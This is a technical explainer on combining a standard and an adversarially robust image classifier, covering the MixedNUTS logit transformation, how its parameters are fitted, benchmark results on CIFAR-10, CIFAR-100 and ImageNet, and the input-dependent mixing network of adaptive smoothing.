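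Next, the user should count how often each model is right when the other is wrong. For the CIFAR-100 pair with clean accuracies of 91.38% and 75.22%, let x be the number of test images that only the robust classifier gets right. The 10,000 images then divide as follows.

| | Robust classifier right | Robust classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier right | 7,522 − x | 1,616 + x |
| Standard classifier wrong | x | 862 − x |

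The top-right cell counts the mistakes that the standard classifier could correct. If x is 0, this count equals the gap in clean accuracy, 1,616 images or about 16 points. MixedNUTS assumes that x is close to 0 because the standard classifier is much more accurate. If x is larger, a perfect combination could beat both models, but a real mixture may also lose some of the x images that only the robust classifier gets right. If the top-right count is small, mixing can correct few mistakes, however good the margins are.

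The last step is to measure the robust classifier's margins. For correct answers under attack, the user needs an attack that keeps searching for the smallest margin, preferably one that wasn't used to train the model. For mistakes on clean images, only the images that the standard classifier gets right are relevant. MixedNUTS normally uses all the robust classifier's clean mistakes, assuming that its margins don't depend on whether the standard classifier is right. When that assumption fails, Bai and colleagues recommend using only the mistakes on images that the standard classifier gets right.

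The margin can also mislead because the correct class isn't always the runner-up. Suppose the robust classifier gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the correct class is C. The margin is only 0.10, but C trails A by 0.40. At α = 0.8, even if the standard classifier is certain of C, the mixture gives C 0.28 and A 0.40, so it still picks A. On clean mistakes, the user should therefore record how far the correct class trails the first choice.

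With both sets of measurements, the user can choose a threshold that protects, say, 95% of the correct answers under attack, and see what share of the correctable mistakes falls below it. Suppose that for the CIFAR-100 pair, with x equal to 0, the share is 40%. Mixing would then correct about 646 images, raising clean accuracy by 6.5 points and lowering robust accuracy by at most about 2.1 points. If the share were only 5%, the gain would be 0.8 points, no better than the lottery, and the user should look for another robust classifier.

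When one robust candidate has the higher robust accuracy and another has the better margins, Bai and colleagues suggest comparing the share of all images that each model classifies correctly under attack with a certain minimum margin. Suppose one model has a robust accuracy of 60% and keeps the required margin on 70% of the images it classifies correctly under attack, while another has a robust accuracy of 55% and keeps the margin on 85%. The second is better for mixing because it meets both conditions on 46.8% of all images, compared with 42% for the first. This comparison ignores mistakes on clean images, so those need a separate check.

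Bai and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and margins. They consider leading robust models usually safe to use because most have the property, but a high rank does not guarantee wide separation.

### How much accuracy mixing can recover

For MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues took the most robust model that RobustBench listed for each dataset in 2024 and paired it with a strong standard model.

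| Dataset | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard model | Clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | ResNet-152 | 98.50% | 5.23 points |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 16.16 points |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | ConvNeXt V2-L | 86.18% | 7.26 points |

If the standard model is right wherever the robust one is, mixing can raise the robust model's clean accuracy by at most the gap between the two models. This gap is by far the largest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the robust model is so accurate that a perfect mixture would add only about 5 points. On ImageNet, the standard model mislabels nearly 14% of images, so mixing could correct at most about a third of the robust model's mistakes.

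These gaps shrink as robust models improve. A robust CIFAR-100 model from 2020 had a clean accuracy of 69.15%, about 22 points below the same standard model. The 2024 rankings are already out of date for choosing a model, since researchers keep adding models to RobustBench. Bunzel's comparison showed that some gap remained in 2026.

The model with the highest listed score is not always the best choice. When Bai and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models in their adaptive smoothing paper, SODEF had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.28%. AutoAttack had marked this result as potentially unreliable, and an adaptive attack designed for that defence lowered it to 64.20%. Bai and colleagues built their mixture on the model with the next-highest score, 70.69%.

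## Reshaping the robust model's confidence: MixedNUTS

Fixed mixing uses both classifiers' probabilities unchanged, so the robust classifier's margins limit how well it works. MixedNUTS also needs no training, but it changes the probabilities before mixing them. It makes the robust classifier's confident predictions more confident and its uncertain ones less confident. Each classifier's top-ranked class stays the same, with rare exceptions.

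### A one-hot output for the standard classifier

The first change applies temperature scaling to the standard classifier, which means dividing its logits by a constant T before applying softmax. A T below 1 widens the margins, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the top class approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Bai and colleagues set T to 0, so the standard classifier outputs a one-hot vector, with a 1 for its top class and a 0 for every other class. In practice the program only has to look up the top class.

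This gives the standard classifier's answer as much influence as the mixing weight allows, which helps on clean images, where that classifier is usually right. It makes little difference under attack, because the standard classifier's margin is already close to 1 when it is fooled.

Setting T = 0 improves measured robust accuracy only slightly. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, robust accuracy was 41.3% at T = 1, 41.4% at T = 0.5 and 41.6% at T = 0, a total difference of three images. The stronger reason for choosing T = 0 is that it makes the mixture simple enough to analyse exactly.

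### When the mixture follows the standard classifier

Let k be the standard classifier's top class and y the robust classifier's, and let q_i be the probability that the robust classifier gives class i after the transformation described below. In the mixture, class k scores (1−α) + αq_k, and every other class i scores αq_i. If k and y are the same class, the mixture predicts it. If they differ, y still beats every class except k, because q_y is the largest of the robust classifier's probabilities. The mixture therefore always returns either y or k. It returns k when

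$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha q_k > \alpha q_y, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q_y - q_k < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The threshold is the one in the margin condition that Bai and colleagues proved for fixed mixing. In fixed mixing, a margin below the threshold did not always change the label, because the standard classifier might give its label a probability below 1. With a one-hot output that probability is always 1, so the rule is exact. MixedNUTS amounts to a switch that uses the robust classifier's label when that label's margin over k is large enough and the standard classifier's label otherwise.

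The lead over k can differ from the confidence margin, which is the lead over the runner-up. Bai and colleagues treat the two as equal in one proof, where they state that the mixture corrects a clean mistake exactly when the standard classifier is right and the robust classifier's margin is below the threshold. A small margin is necessary but not sufficient, because the true class may not be the runner-up.

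For attacked images, the margin is the right quantity, because in the worst case the attacker drives the standard classifier to the runner-up.

### The logit transformation

The second change reshapes the robust classifier's logits in five steps. The program normalises them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, adds a constant c, applies a function called GELU, raises the result to the power p while keeping its sign, and multiplies by s. Writing LN for the normalisation, the transformed logits are

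$$h^{M}(x) = s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h(x)) + c\big)$$

Softmax then turns them into the probabilities q_i.

Normalising comes first because the later steps depend on the size of the logits, which varies between models and images. It also tends to separate two kinds of uncertainty, one where all the classes have similar logits and one where only the top two do. Bai and colleagues compare the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) with (−2, 1, 1.1). The top class leads by 0.1 in both, and softmax gives probability margins of about 0.03 and 0.05. Normalising stretches the first set to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and shrinks the second to (−1.41, 0.67, 0.74), which changes the margins to 0.51 and 0.03. Bai and colleagues suggest that the second kind is more common among wrong predictions, which would explain why normalising often helps.

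GELU is t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings very negative ones close to 0. Since c is negative in the fitted models, a logit has to exceed −c to stay positive at this step. Raising the result to the power p then enlarges numbers above 1 and shrinks those below it. With p = 4, for example, 2 becomes 16 and 0.5 becomes 0.0625. Finally, scaling by s sets how strongly softmax responds to the remaining differences.

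If GELU is replaced by a linear function and p is 1, only the normalisation and a temperature remain. Ordinary temperature scaling stretches every prediction by the same factor, while raising logits to the power p scales high and low logits by different factors.

As t decreases, GELU falls to about −0.17 near t = −0.75 and then rises back towards 0, so it can reverse the order of two low-ranked classes. The top class stays on top whenever its normalised logit exceeds −c, because its transformed logit is then positive and larger than all the others. If every shifted logit is negative, the transformation can change the predicted class. For CIFAR-10 this does not affect the mixture's prediction, because the transformed logits then lie within about 0.004 of each other. The margin is too small to meet the threshold, so the mixture returns the standard classifier's label.

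### Two predictions worked through

For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues fitted s = 5, c = −1.10, p = 4 and α = 0.999. The threshold is 0.001/0.999, or about 0.0010.

Suppose first that the robust classifier clearly prefers one class, with a normalised logit of 3 for that class and −1/3 for each of the other nine. These logits have mean 0 and variance 1. The shift changes them to 1.90 and −1.433, and GELU then gives 1.845 and −0.109. Raising these to the fourth power gives 11.60 and 0.00014, and restoring the signs and multiplying by 5 gives 57.99 and −0.0007. After softmax, the top class's probability is within 10⁻²⁴ of 1. The margin has risen from 0.73 before the transformation to almost exactly 1, so the mixture returns the robust classifier's label whatever the standard classifier predicts.

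In the second prediction, the logits are spread out and no class stands clear.

| Normalised logit | After adding c | After GELU | Transformed logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.1637 | 0.00359 | 0.10041 |
| 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.0902 | 0.00033 | 0.10008 |
| 0.96 | −0.14 | −0.0622 | −0.00007 | 0.10004 |
| 0.59 | −0.51 | −0.1556 | −0.00293 | 0.09975 |
| 0.22 | −0.88 | −0.1667 | −0.00386 | 0.09966 |
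| −0.15 | −1.25 | −0.1321 | −0.00152 | 0.09990 |
| −0.51 | −1.61 | −0.0865 | −0.00028 | 0.10002 |
| −0.88 | −1.98 | −0.0472 | −0.00002 | 0.10004 |
| −1.25 | −2.35 | −0.0221 | about 0 | 0.10005 |
| −1.61 | −2.71 | −0.0091 | about 0 | 0.10005 |

The margin is now 0.0003, down from 0.026 before the last four steps. If the standard classifier picks the runner-up, that class scores 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.10008 = 0.1010 in the mixture and the robust classifier's top class scores 0.999 × 0.10041 = 0.1003, so the mixture outputs the standard classifier's label. The same would happen if the standard classifier picked any other class, because even the lowest probability in the table is only 0.0007 below the highest.

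Even with an α of 0.999, the standard classifier's share of 0.001 is therefore enough to decide any prediction for which the transformation has made the robust model's probabilities nearly equal. Bai and colleagues give α to three decimals, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0015, but the margin of 0.0003 is below that entire range.

Bai and colleagues describe the transformation as reducing the robust classifier's influence when classes compete. In their three-class example, a margin of 0.70 grows to 0.93 and a margin of 0.047 shrinks to 0.0013. With ten classes, the effect depends on how many of them compete. Suppose the top two normalised logits are 1.95 and 1.90 and the other eight average −0.48. The margin is only about 0.02 before the last four steps, narrower than in the spread-out prediction, but about 0.06 after them. This is more than 50 times the threshold,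 so the mixed classifier keeps the robust classifier's label. Two closely competing classes out of three cannot both have normalised logits much above 0.71, but two out of ten can both reach 2, well above the cutoff of 1.10.

On CIFAR-10, then, the fitted transformation mostly leaves the decision to the standard classifier when the robust classifier's probability is spread across many classes. When two classes are nearly tied and well ahead of the rest, the robust classifier still decides, even though the standard classifier might have been right. The CIFAR-100 histograms in Bai and colleagues show that most margins on the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images stay small after the transformation, so diffuse predictions are probably common among those mistakes.

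### Fitting the four numbers

The user has to choose s, p, c, α and β, where β is the share of the robust classifier's robust accuracy that the mixture should keep. Bai and colleagues used β = 98.5% for both CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet. Their search algorithm attacks only the robust classifier, and only once, because attacking the complete mixture at every candidate setting, though ideal, would take far too long.

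1. Run the robust classifier on a set of labelled images, 1,000 by default, and save the normalised logits for every clean image that it gets wrong.
2. Attack the robust classifier, with its logits normalised but not yet transformed, and save the logits for every attacked image that it still gets right.
3. List eight candidate values each for s, p and c, which gives 512 combinations.
4. For each combination, transform the saved logits and compute the margins. Set the threshold so that a share β of the correct attacked predictions have margins at or above it.
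5. Count the share of clean mistakes whose margins also reach the threshold. These are the mistakes that the standard classifier cannot correct.
6. Keep the combination that leaves the smallest share, and calculate α as 1/(1 + threshold).

In symbols, with m for the margin of the transformed robust classifier, the algorithm approximately solves

$$\min_{s,p,c,\alpha}\; P_{\text{clean mistakes}}\Big[m \ge \tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{correct under attack}}\Big[m \ge \tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big] \ge \beta$$

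The user doesn't need to search over α, because the best α always meets the constraint exactly. If more than a share β of the attacked predictions cleared the threshold, the user could raise the threshold a little and let the standard classifier correct more mistakes.

The attack in the second step is minimum-margin AutoAttack, the modified attack used to measure the margins of robust models. This attack takes most of the time, about 63 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and 2 hours 50 minutes for 1,000 ImageNet images on one Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics card. The search over 512 combinations takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. A user who later wants a different balance can change β and repeat only the search.

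| Dataset | s | c | p | α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.0142 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.0030 |

All three CIFAR-10 values lie at the edge of the range Bai and colleagues searched. They tried s up to 5, c down to −1.1 and p up to 4, so a better combination may exist outside those limits. The gain would probably be small, because on CIFAR-100 they found that many combinations performed almost equally well. They also advise against very large exponents, which can cause numerical errors.

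### What the two theorems give

Bai and colleagues use two assumptions and two theorems to justify fitting on the robust classifier's margins alone. They assume that the standard classifier is right on every clean image the robust classifier gets right, and that the transformation never changes the robust classifier's predicted class.

The robustness theorem assumes only that predicted classes do not change. Suppose the robust classifier classifies 42.67% of images correctly under attack, as on CIFAR-100, and keeps a margin above the threshold on 98.5% of those. The mixture is then correct on at least 0.985 × 42.67%, or 42.0%, of images, however badly the attack misleads the standard classifier. The guarantee depends on the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation could produce in the transformed model. The algorithm only estimates that margin, using an attack on a different version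 of the model, so a fitted β is a target and not a proven minimum.

The theorem on clean accuracy assumes that the standard classifier is right wherever the robust one is. It also assumes that the robust classifier's margin on a mistake does not depend on whether the standard classifier is right. Under these conditions, leaving the fewest confident mistakes is the same as maximising the mixture's clean accuracy. If o is the share of clean mistakes with margins at or above the threshold, and A_g and A_h are the clean accuracies of the standard and robust classifiers, the theorem's reasoning gives the mixture a clean accuracy of

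$$A_h + (1-o)(A_g - A_h)$$

This makes it possible to check the assumptions. On CIFAR-100 the algorithm reached o = 50.0%, so the predicted clean accuracy is 75.22 + 0.5 × 16.16, or 83.30%. The measured accuracy was 83.08%. The assumptions are not exactly true, and the proof uses the margin where it should use the lead over the true class, but together these errors seem to matter little for this pair. Using the lead over the true class in the fifth step would remove the error in the proof without requiring the standard classifier to be run.

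In their appendices, Bai and colleagues consider clean images that only the robust classifier gets right, which would violate one of their assumptions. They expect few such images and point out that the mixture can still get them right, though the theorem doesn't rely on this. But if the robust classifier is unsure on such an image, the mixture can return the standard classifier's wrong answer. Neither outcome affects the robustness target.

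If the transformation changes predicted classes, it may correct mistakes, which only helps, or it may make correct predictions wrong, which can invalidate the robustness theorem. Bai and colleagues recommend measuring the transformed robust classifier's clean accuracy on its own and changing the search ranges if that accuracy has dropped. For their own models, it fell from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10, a net loss of two images in 10,000, and stayed the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

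If the robust classifier's margins depend on whether the standard classifier is right, the remedy is to count only the mistakes that the standard classifier could correct. This makes the fit depend on both models. Without this adjustment, the user can switch to a better standard classifier and keep the same s, p, c and α.

### Results on three datasets

Bai and colleagues applied the method to the three pairs of models chosen from the 2024 rankings. They accidentally swapped the column headings in their list of these models, so the standard networks, ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt V2-L, appear there as the robust ones. They scored each mixture with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the method. They used all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 images for ImageNet, a number their released code also specifies.

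Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy. The last column is β times the robust classifier's own robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | Mixture without the transformation | MixedNUTS | Robust accuracy implied by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 94.51% / 68.64% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 78.93% / 40.13% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 42.0% |
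| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 80.82% / 55.66% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 59.0% |

The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where the mixture makes 786 fewer mistakes than the robust classifier on 10,000 clean images and loses 87 correct answers under attack. It closes 49% of the gap in clean accuracy between the two base models, compared with 37% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet.

The transformation accounts for a good part of this. On all three datasets, MixedNUTS has higher clean and robust accuracy than a mixture of the same models without the transformation. The improvement is mostly in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (4.2 points) and mostly in robust accuracy on ImageNet (2.8 points).

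Bai and colleagues also say that, in relative terms, the clean error rate falls 6 to 21 times as much as the robust error rate rises. That is correct for the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet the clean error rate falls by 12.14% and the robust error rate rises by 2.62%, a ratio of about 4.6.

The effect looks larger on margins than on accuracy. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the robust classifier's median margin when it is right under AutoAttack and its median margin when it is wrong on clean images.

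| Dataset | Original logits | Normalised only | Fully transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.534 | 0.386 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.376 | 0.481 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet | 0.525 | 0.837 | 0.980 |

Normalising alone widens the gap on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but narrows it on CIFAR-10, where having only ten classes limits how large a normalised margin can be. After the full transformation, the gap is close to its maximum of 1 on every dataset, yet the mixtures recover only a third to a half of the difference in clean accuracy. The median describes a typical image, but the threshold depends on the narrowest 1% or 1.5% of margins among correct answers under attack, and many clean mistakes have wider margins than these.

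When Bai and colleagues published these results, their mixtures had higher clean accuracy than any single robust model on RobustBench. They ranked second in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and third on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ranking has since changed. Bunzel lists a single network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which could serve as the robust half of a new mixture. Bunzel also reports that MixedNUTS trails the best standard CIFAR-10 model by 4.27 points, but that gap corresponds to adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy of 95.23%, while MixedNUTS scored 95.19%.

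### Why robust accuracy falls short of the target

All three mixtures miss the robust accuracy implied by β, by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The most likely cause is the attack in the second step of the algorithm. This attack minimises the margin of the normalised model, and another perturbation may reduce the margin of the transformed model further. In that case, the saved margins are too wide, so the algorithm sets the threshold too high and α too low.

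Bai and colleagues tested this approximation on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed model directly and recalculating the share of clean mistakes that the standard classifier could not correct. The share rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. They conclude that the algorithm still works despite the mismatch. By the formula for clean accuracy, choosing α from the recalculated margins would have given about 80.6% instead of 83.1%. A user who needs the robustness target to hold reliably should therefore expect a smaller gain in clean accuracy.

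The actual shortfall is much smaller than one might expect from the recalculation, probably because the theorem assumes the worst case. When an attack pushes an image's margin below the threshold, the mixed classifier gets the image wrong only if the same perturbation also drives the standard classifier to a suitable wrong class, and a single perturbation cannot always do both.

Sampling error may also contribute, since the threshold depends on very few images. On CIFAR-100, the robust classifier is right on about 430 of 1,000 attacked images, so the 1.5% that sets the threshold is only six or seven images. But chance would be as likely to push the result above the target as below it. The gap also seems to exist on the images used for fitting. The robust classifier scored 43.0% on 1,000 attacked CIFAR-100 images, and the mixture scored 41.6% on the 1,000 images used for fitting. If these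 are the same images, as seems likely, the mixture kept only 96.7% of the correct answers, although the algorithm had set the share to 98.5% on those images.

A practical remedy is to set β slightly above the desired share, attack the finished mixture, and adjust β if necessary. Each adjustment requires only repeating the search and attacking the new mixture.

### Which choices matter

Bai and colleagues compared GELU with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and with a linear function, which leaves the numbers unchanged. For CIFAR-10 they used a smaller robust network, a ResNet-18, so the fitted values differ from those of the main experiment. The last column shows the share of clean mistakes that the standard classifier cannot correct.

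| Dataset | Function | s | c | p | α | Confident clean mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 0.050 | none | 9.14 | 0.963 | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 10.4 | −0.750 | 4.00 | 0.934 | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 2.59 | −0.750 | 4.00 | 0.997 | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear | 0.000005 | none | 10.5 | 0.880 | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 0.612 | −2.29 | 4.00 | 0.972 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 50.0% |

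The choice of function barely affects the result. A linear function does as well as the others if the exponent is around 9 or 10, so the exponent seems to provide most of the separation. Bai and colleagues chose GELU because it needs less extreme numbers, which lowers the risk of numerical errors.

Fitting the transformation's exponent, shift and scale improves accuracy much more than applying GELU alone. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the mixture without a transformation had a clean accuracy of 77.6% and a robust accuracy of 39.9%. GELU alone gave 77.9% and 40.4%, and the fitted transformation gave 82.8% and 41.6%.

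Because the 1,000 fitting images were part of the test sets, Bai and colleagues checked for overfitting by scoring those images separately from the rest.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fitting images | Clean accuracy, other images | Robust accuracy, fitting images | Robust accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.18% | 69.20% | 69.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.80% | 83.11% | 41.60% | 41.82% |
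| ImageNet | 82.60% | 81.20% | 60.80% | 57.93% |

The CIFAR scores show no sign of overfitting, as expected with only four numbers to fit. On ImageNet, robust accuracy is 2.9 points lower on the images not used for fitting than on those that were. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the small test set, which has five images per class, and a difference of this size could arise by chance. Still, the fitting images make up a fifth of the ImageNet test set, and excluding them gives a stricter estimate of the mixture's robust accuracy, 57.93% instead of 58.50%.

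Using fewer images would shorten the slowest step. With 300 CIFAR-100 images instead of 1,000, clean accuracy was 83.0% and robust accuracy 41.5%, almost the same as with the full set. With 100 images, clean accuracy rose to 85.1% and robust accuracy fell to 39.5%. The small sample probably explains the direction of this shift. The robust classifier is right under attack on only about 43 of 100 images, and 1.5% of 43 is less than one image. The threshold then depends on the one or two narrowest margins in the sample, and the narrowest of 43 margins is usually wider than the true 1.5% point. The algorithm therefore tends to set the threshold too high, which favours the standard classifier. A user with few images can still use them for fitting, but should check the resulting robust accuracy on other images.

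### Models that hide their gradients

MixedNUTS needs only a class label from the standard classifier, so any system that outputs a class from the right list can serve as that classifier. Bai and colleagues mention large vision-language models as an example. The method needs all the logits or all the probabilities from the robust classifier. Either works because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which normalising removes.

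The numbers are hard to fit when the robust classifier is closed, because the Auto-PGD attacks used for fitting need gradients. Bai and colleagues suggest replacing these attacks with a gradient-free one such as Square, modified to record the smallest margin. One could also fit the numbers on a similar model whose gradients are available and reuse them, or make an educated guess. Bai and colleagues chose values by hand while developing the method, before they had written the algorithm.

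MixedNUTS tests whether fitted values carry over between models by running the algorithm on three robust CIFAR-10 models. The algorithm chose s = 5.0 and c = −1.1 for all three, with exponents of 4.0, 4.0 and 2.71. The agreement on s and c is weaker evidence than it looks, because 5.0 and −1.1 are the limits of the range searched for CIFAR-10. Three models with different optimal values beyond those limits would all be assigned the same two numbers.

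The comparison also covers only s, p and c. The right α depends on how narrow the robust classifier's own margins become under attack, and a wrong α moves the threshold directly. Someone who reuses s, p and c should still attack the closed model without gradients on a few hundred images and set α from the margins that remain. An attack without gradients is usually weaker, so those margins will probably be too wide, and a somewhat larger α is safer.

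## Letting the weight depend on the input: adaptive smoothing

MixedNUTS reshapes the robust classifier's confidence but mixes every image with the same weight. Adaptive smoothing, which Bai and colleagues introduced about a year earlier, varies the weight by image. A small third network, the mixing network, computes the weight α for each image, and the program then averages the two classifiers' probabilities as in fixed mixing. Only the mixing network needs training, so both base classifiers stay frozen.

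### Why one weight does not suit every image

A fixed weight α sets a single threshold, (1−α)/α, for the robust classifier's margin. Suppose that on a clean image the robust classifier puts a wrong class 0.10 ahead of the true one, while the standard classifier gives the true class probability 1. The mixture is correct only if the threshold is above 0.10, so α must be below 0.909. On a second image, an attack has cut the robust classifier's lead for the true class to 0.05 and made the standard classifier give the runner-up probability 1. The mixture is correct here only if the threshold is below 0.05, so α must be above 0.952. No fixed weight classifies both images correctly, but a function that returns 0.85 for the first and 0.98 for the second does.

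Such a function has to separate clean images from attacked ones, but the best weight also depends on which model the attacker used. The standard classifier is better on clean images, while the robust classifier is better on images altered with the standard classifier's gradients. If the attacker used only the robust classifier's gradients, the standard classifier is again better, because perturbations that fool the robust classifier hardly affect the standard one.

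Bai and colleagues looked for the mixing weight α at which the standard network starts to do better than the robust one on attacked images. They mixed two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with a fixed α, attacked the mixture with 20-step PGD, and ran each network separately on the resulting images. They repeated this with other values of α. The robust network did better when α was 0.9967 or less, and the standard network did better above that.

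The attack therefore greatly reduces the standard network's accuracy even when that network supplies only 0.33% of the mixture. Standard networks usually respond much more sharply to small changes than robust ones, which may be why such a small share can steer the attack. An attacker who targets the whole mixture will nearly always produce images that the robust classifier handles better than the standard one. The standard classifier is the better choice under attack mainly when the attacker has a copy of only the robust model.

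### What the existence theorem proves

Bai and colleagues prove that some weight function makes the mixture right whenever either base classifier is right. They assume no point lies within ε of two images from different classes, so every perturbed image has only one true label. For ℓ∞ attacks, this means images of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is about 0.063 and the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found was 0.212, so the assumption holds for the images they measured. The theorem also assumes that some of the models' outputs and gradients are bounded, but the proof never uses this assumption.

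The proof writes the function down directly. For an image x with true label y and any perturbation δ within the attack radius,

$$\alpha(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \text{ gives } x+\delta \text{ the label } y \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mixture uses the standard classifier g alone when g is right and the robust classifier h alone when g is wrong, so it is right whenever either classifier is. Its clean accuracy is therefore at least that of g, and its robust accuracy is at least that of h.

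This function depends on the true label y, which is what a classifier is supposed to find. In a two-class problem, anyone who could compute the function would know the answer, because if g is wrong, the other class must be correct. The theorem shows that averaging two models does not in itself force a loss of accuracy or robustness, but it does not show that a network can learn a suitable function from images.

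Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a good weight function may be hard to find. But they argue that a network only has to improve on a constant weight, which is easier than reproducing the function in the proof. Even a constant weight improves the trade-off, and the network can use any value between 0 and 1 to improve it further.

### The mixing network

Choosing between the two classifiers is similar to deciding whether an image has been attacked, so Bai and colleagues adapted a detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen and colleagues, 2017). The detector is a side branch on an existing classifier. It takes features from an early layer of that classifier and is trained to tell clean images from attacked ones.

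The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes features from both frozen models at two depths. When the base models are ResNets, it starts from the combined outputs of their first convolutional layers. Its later layers also receive features from the base models' second blocks, after a small linear layer reduces the number of features. Bai and colleagues use two depths as a precaution against attacks that make an image's features at one layer resemble those of another image. The final layers average the features over the image and reduce them to a single number, which a sigmoid turns into an α between 0 and 1.

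The output is deterministic because randomized defences are hard to test properly. Every step is differentiable, so the user can train the network by ordinary gradient descent. An attacker can also use gradients to find input changes that lower α and give the standard classifier more influence.

For their final models, Bai and colleagues limited α to a narrow range at test time. The last column gives each range as the margin the robust classifier needs.

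| Dataset | Clean accuracy of the robust classifier | Range of α | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 0.96 to 1 | 0.042 to 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.190 to 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.17% | 0.815 to 0.915 | 0.227 to 0.093 |

Within these ranges, the mixing network never switches completely to the standard classifier, unlike the function in the proof. It only raises or lowers the margin that the robust classifier needs for its answer to stand. This gives up much of the possible benefit when an attacker targets the robust classifier alone. In the second row, for example, a wrong answer from the robust classifier with a margin above 0.190 stands whatever value the network returns. But the lower limit caps the harm that a fooled mixing network can do and makes it possible to certify the mixture.

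During training, α could take any value from 0 to 1, so that the training attacks could exploit the network's weaknesses fully.

### The training loss

Bai and colleagues considered two losses. The first is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, applied to the output of the mixture. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the mixture assigns to the true class, so it directly measures what the user wants to improve. The difficulty is that robust classifiers do much better on their training images than on new ones. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the robust ResNet-18 correctly labels 93.01% of the training images but only 45.55% of the test images.

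When an attacker perturbs a training image through the robust classifier, both classifiers are usually still right, so the loss barely depends on α and training does little to move the network towards the standard classifier. On a test image with the same kind of perturbation, the robust classifier is wrong more than half the time, and a lower α would help.

The second loss, binary cross-entropy, measures how far α is from a target of 0 or 1. Each training image's target depends on whether and how the training program attacked it. This loss does not depend on how well the robust classifier has learned its training images, but it ignores that α matters more for some images than for others. A poor α causes an error on a more vulnerable image but makes no difference when both classifiers are right.

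The composite loss uses both, along with their product:

$$\ell = c_{\text{CE}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}} + c_{\text{BCE}}\,\ell_{\text{BCE}} + c_{\text{prod}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}$$

The product term penalizes a poor α more heavily on images that the mixture gets wrong. Bai and colleagues compared 12 combinations of the three constants on CIFAR-10, with a TRADES network as the robust classifier. They shifted the output of each trained mixing network until the mixture had a clean accuracy of 90%, then attacked the mixture with 20-step PGD using all the gradients. The same kind of shift lets a user change the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining.

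| Method | Accuracy under PGD at 90% clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant weight, no mixing network | 52.6% |
| Cross-entropy alone | 54.4% |
| Binary cross-entropy alone | 54.5% |
| Binary cross-entropy and the product | 55.1% |
| The same, after rescaling the sigmoid's input | 55.7% |

The best combination set c_CE to 0, c_BCE to 1.5 and c_prod to 0.2. These values multiply the binary loss by 1.51 when the mixture gives the true class a probability of 95%, and by 2.10 when that probability is 5%, so the product term makes only a moderate adjustment.

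These results only weakly support the argument for combining the losses. Either loss alone scores within 0.7 points of the best combination, and several combinations score lower than either loss alone, the worst at 52.8%. Most of the improvement over a constant weight comes from having a mixing network at all.

### The objection to detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed Metzen and colleagues' detector by treating the classifier and the detector as one larger classifier and attacking both at once. According to Bai and colleagues, such attacks can bring the detection rate close to zero. The detector works against the kinds of attack used in its training, but not necessarily against others. The same objection applies to the mixing network, because an attacker who can lower α while fooling the standard classifier weakens the defence.

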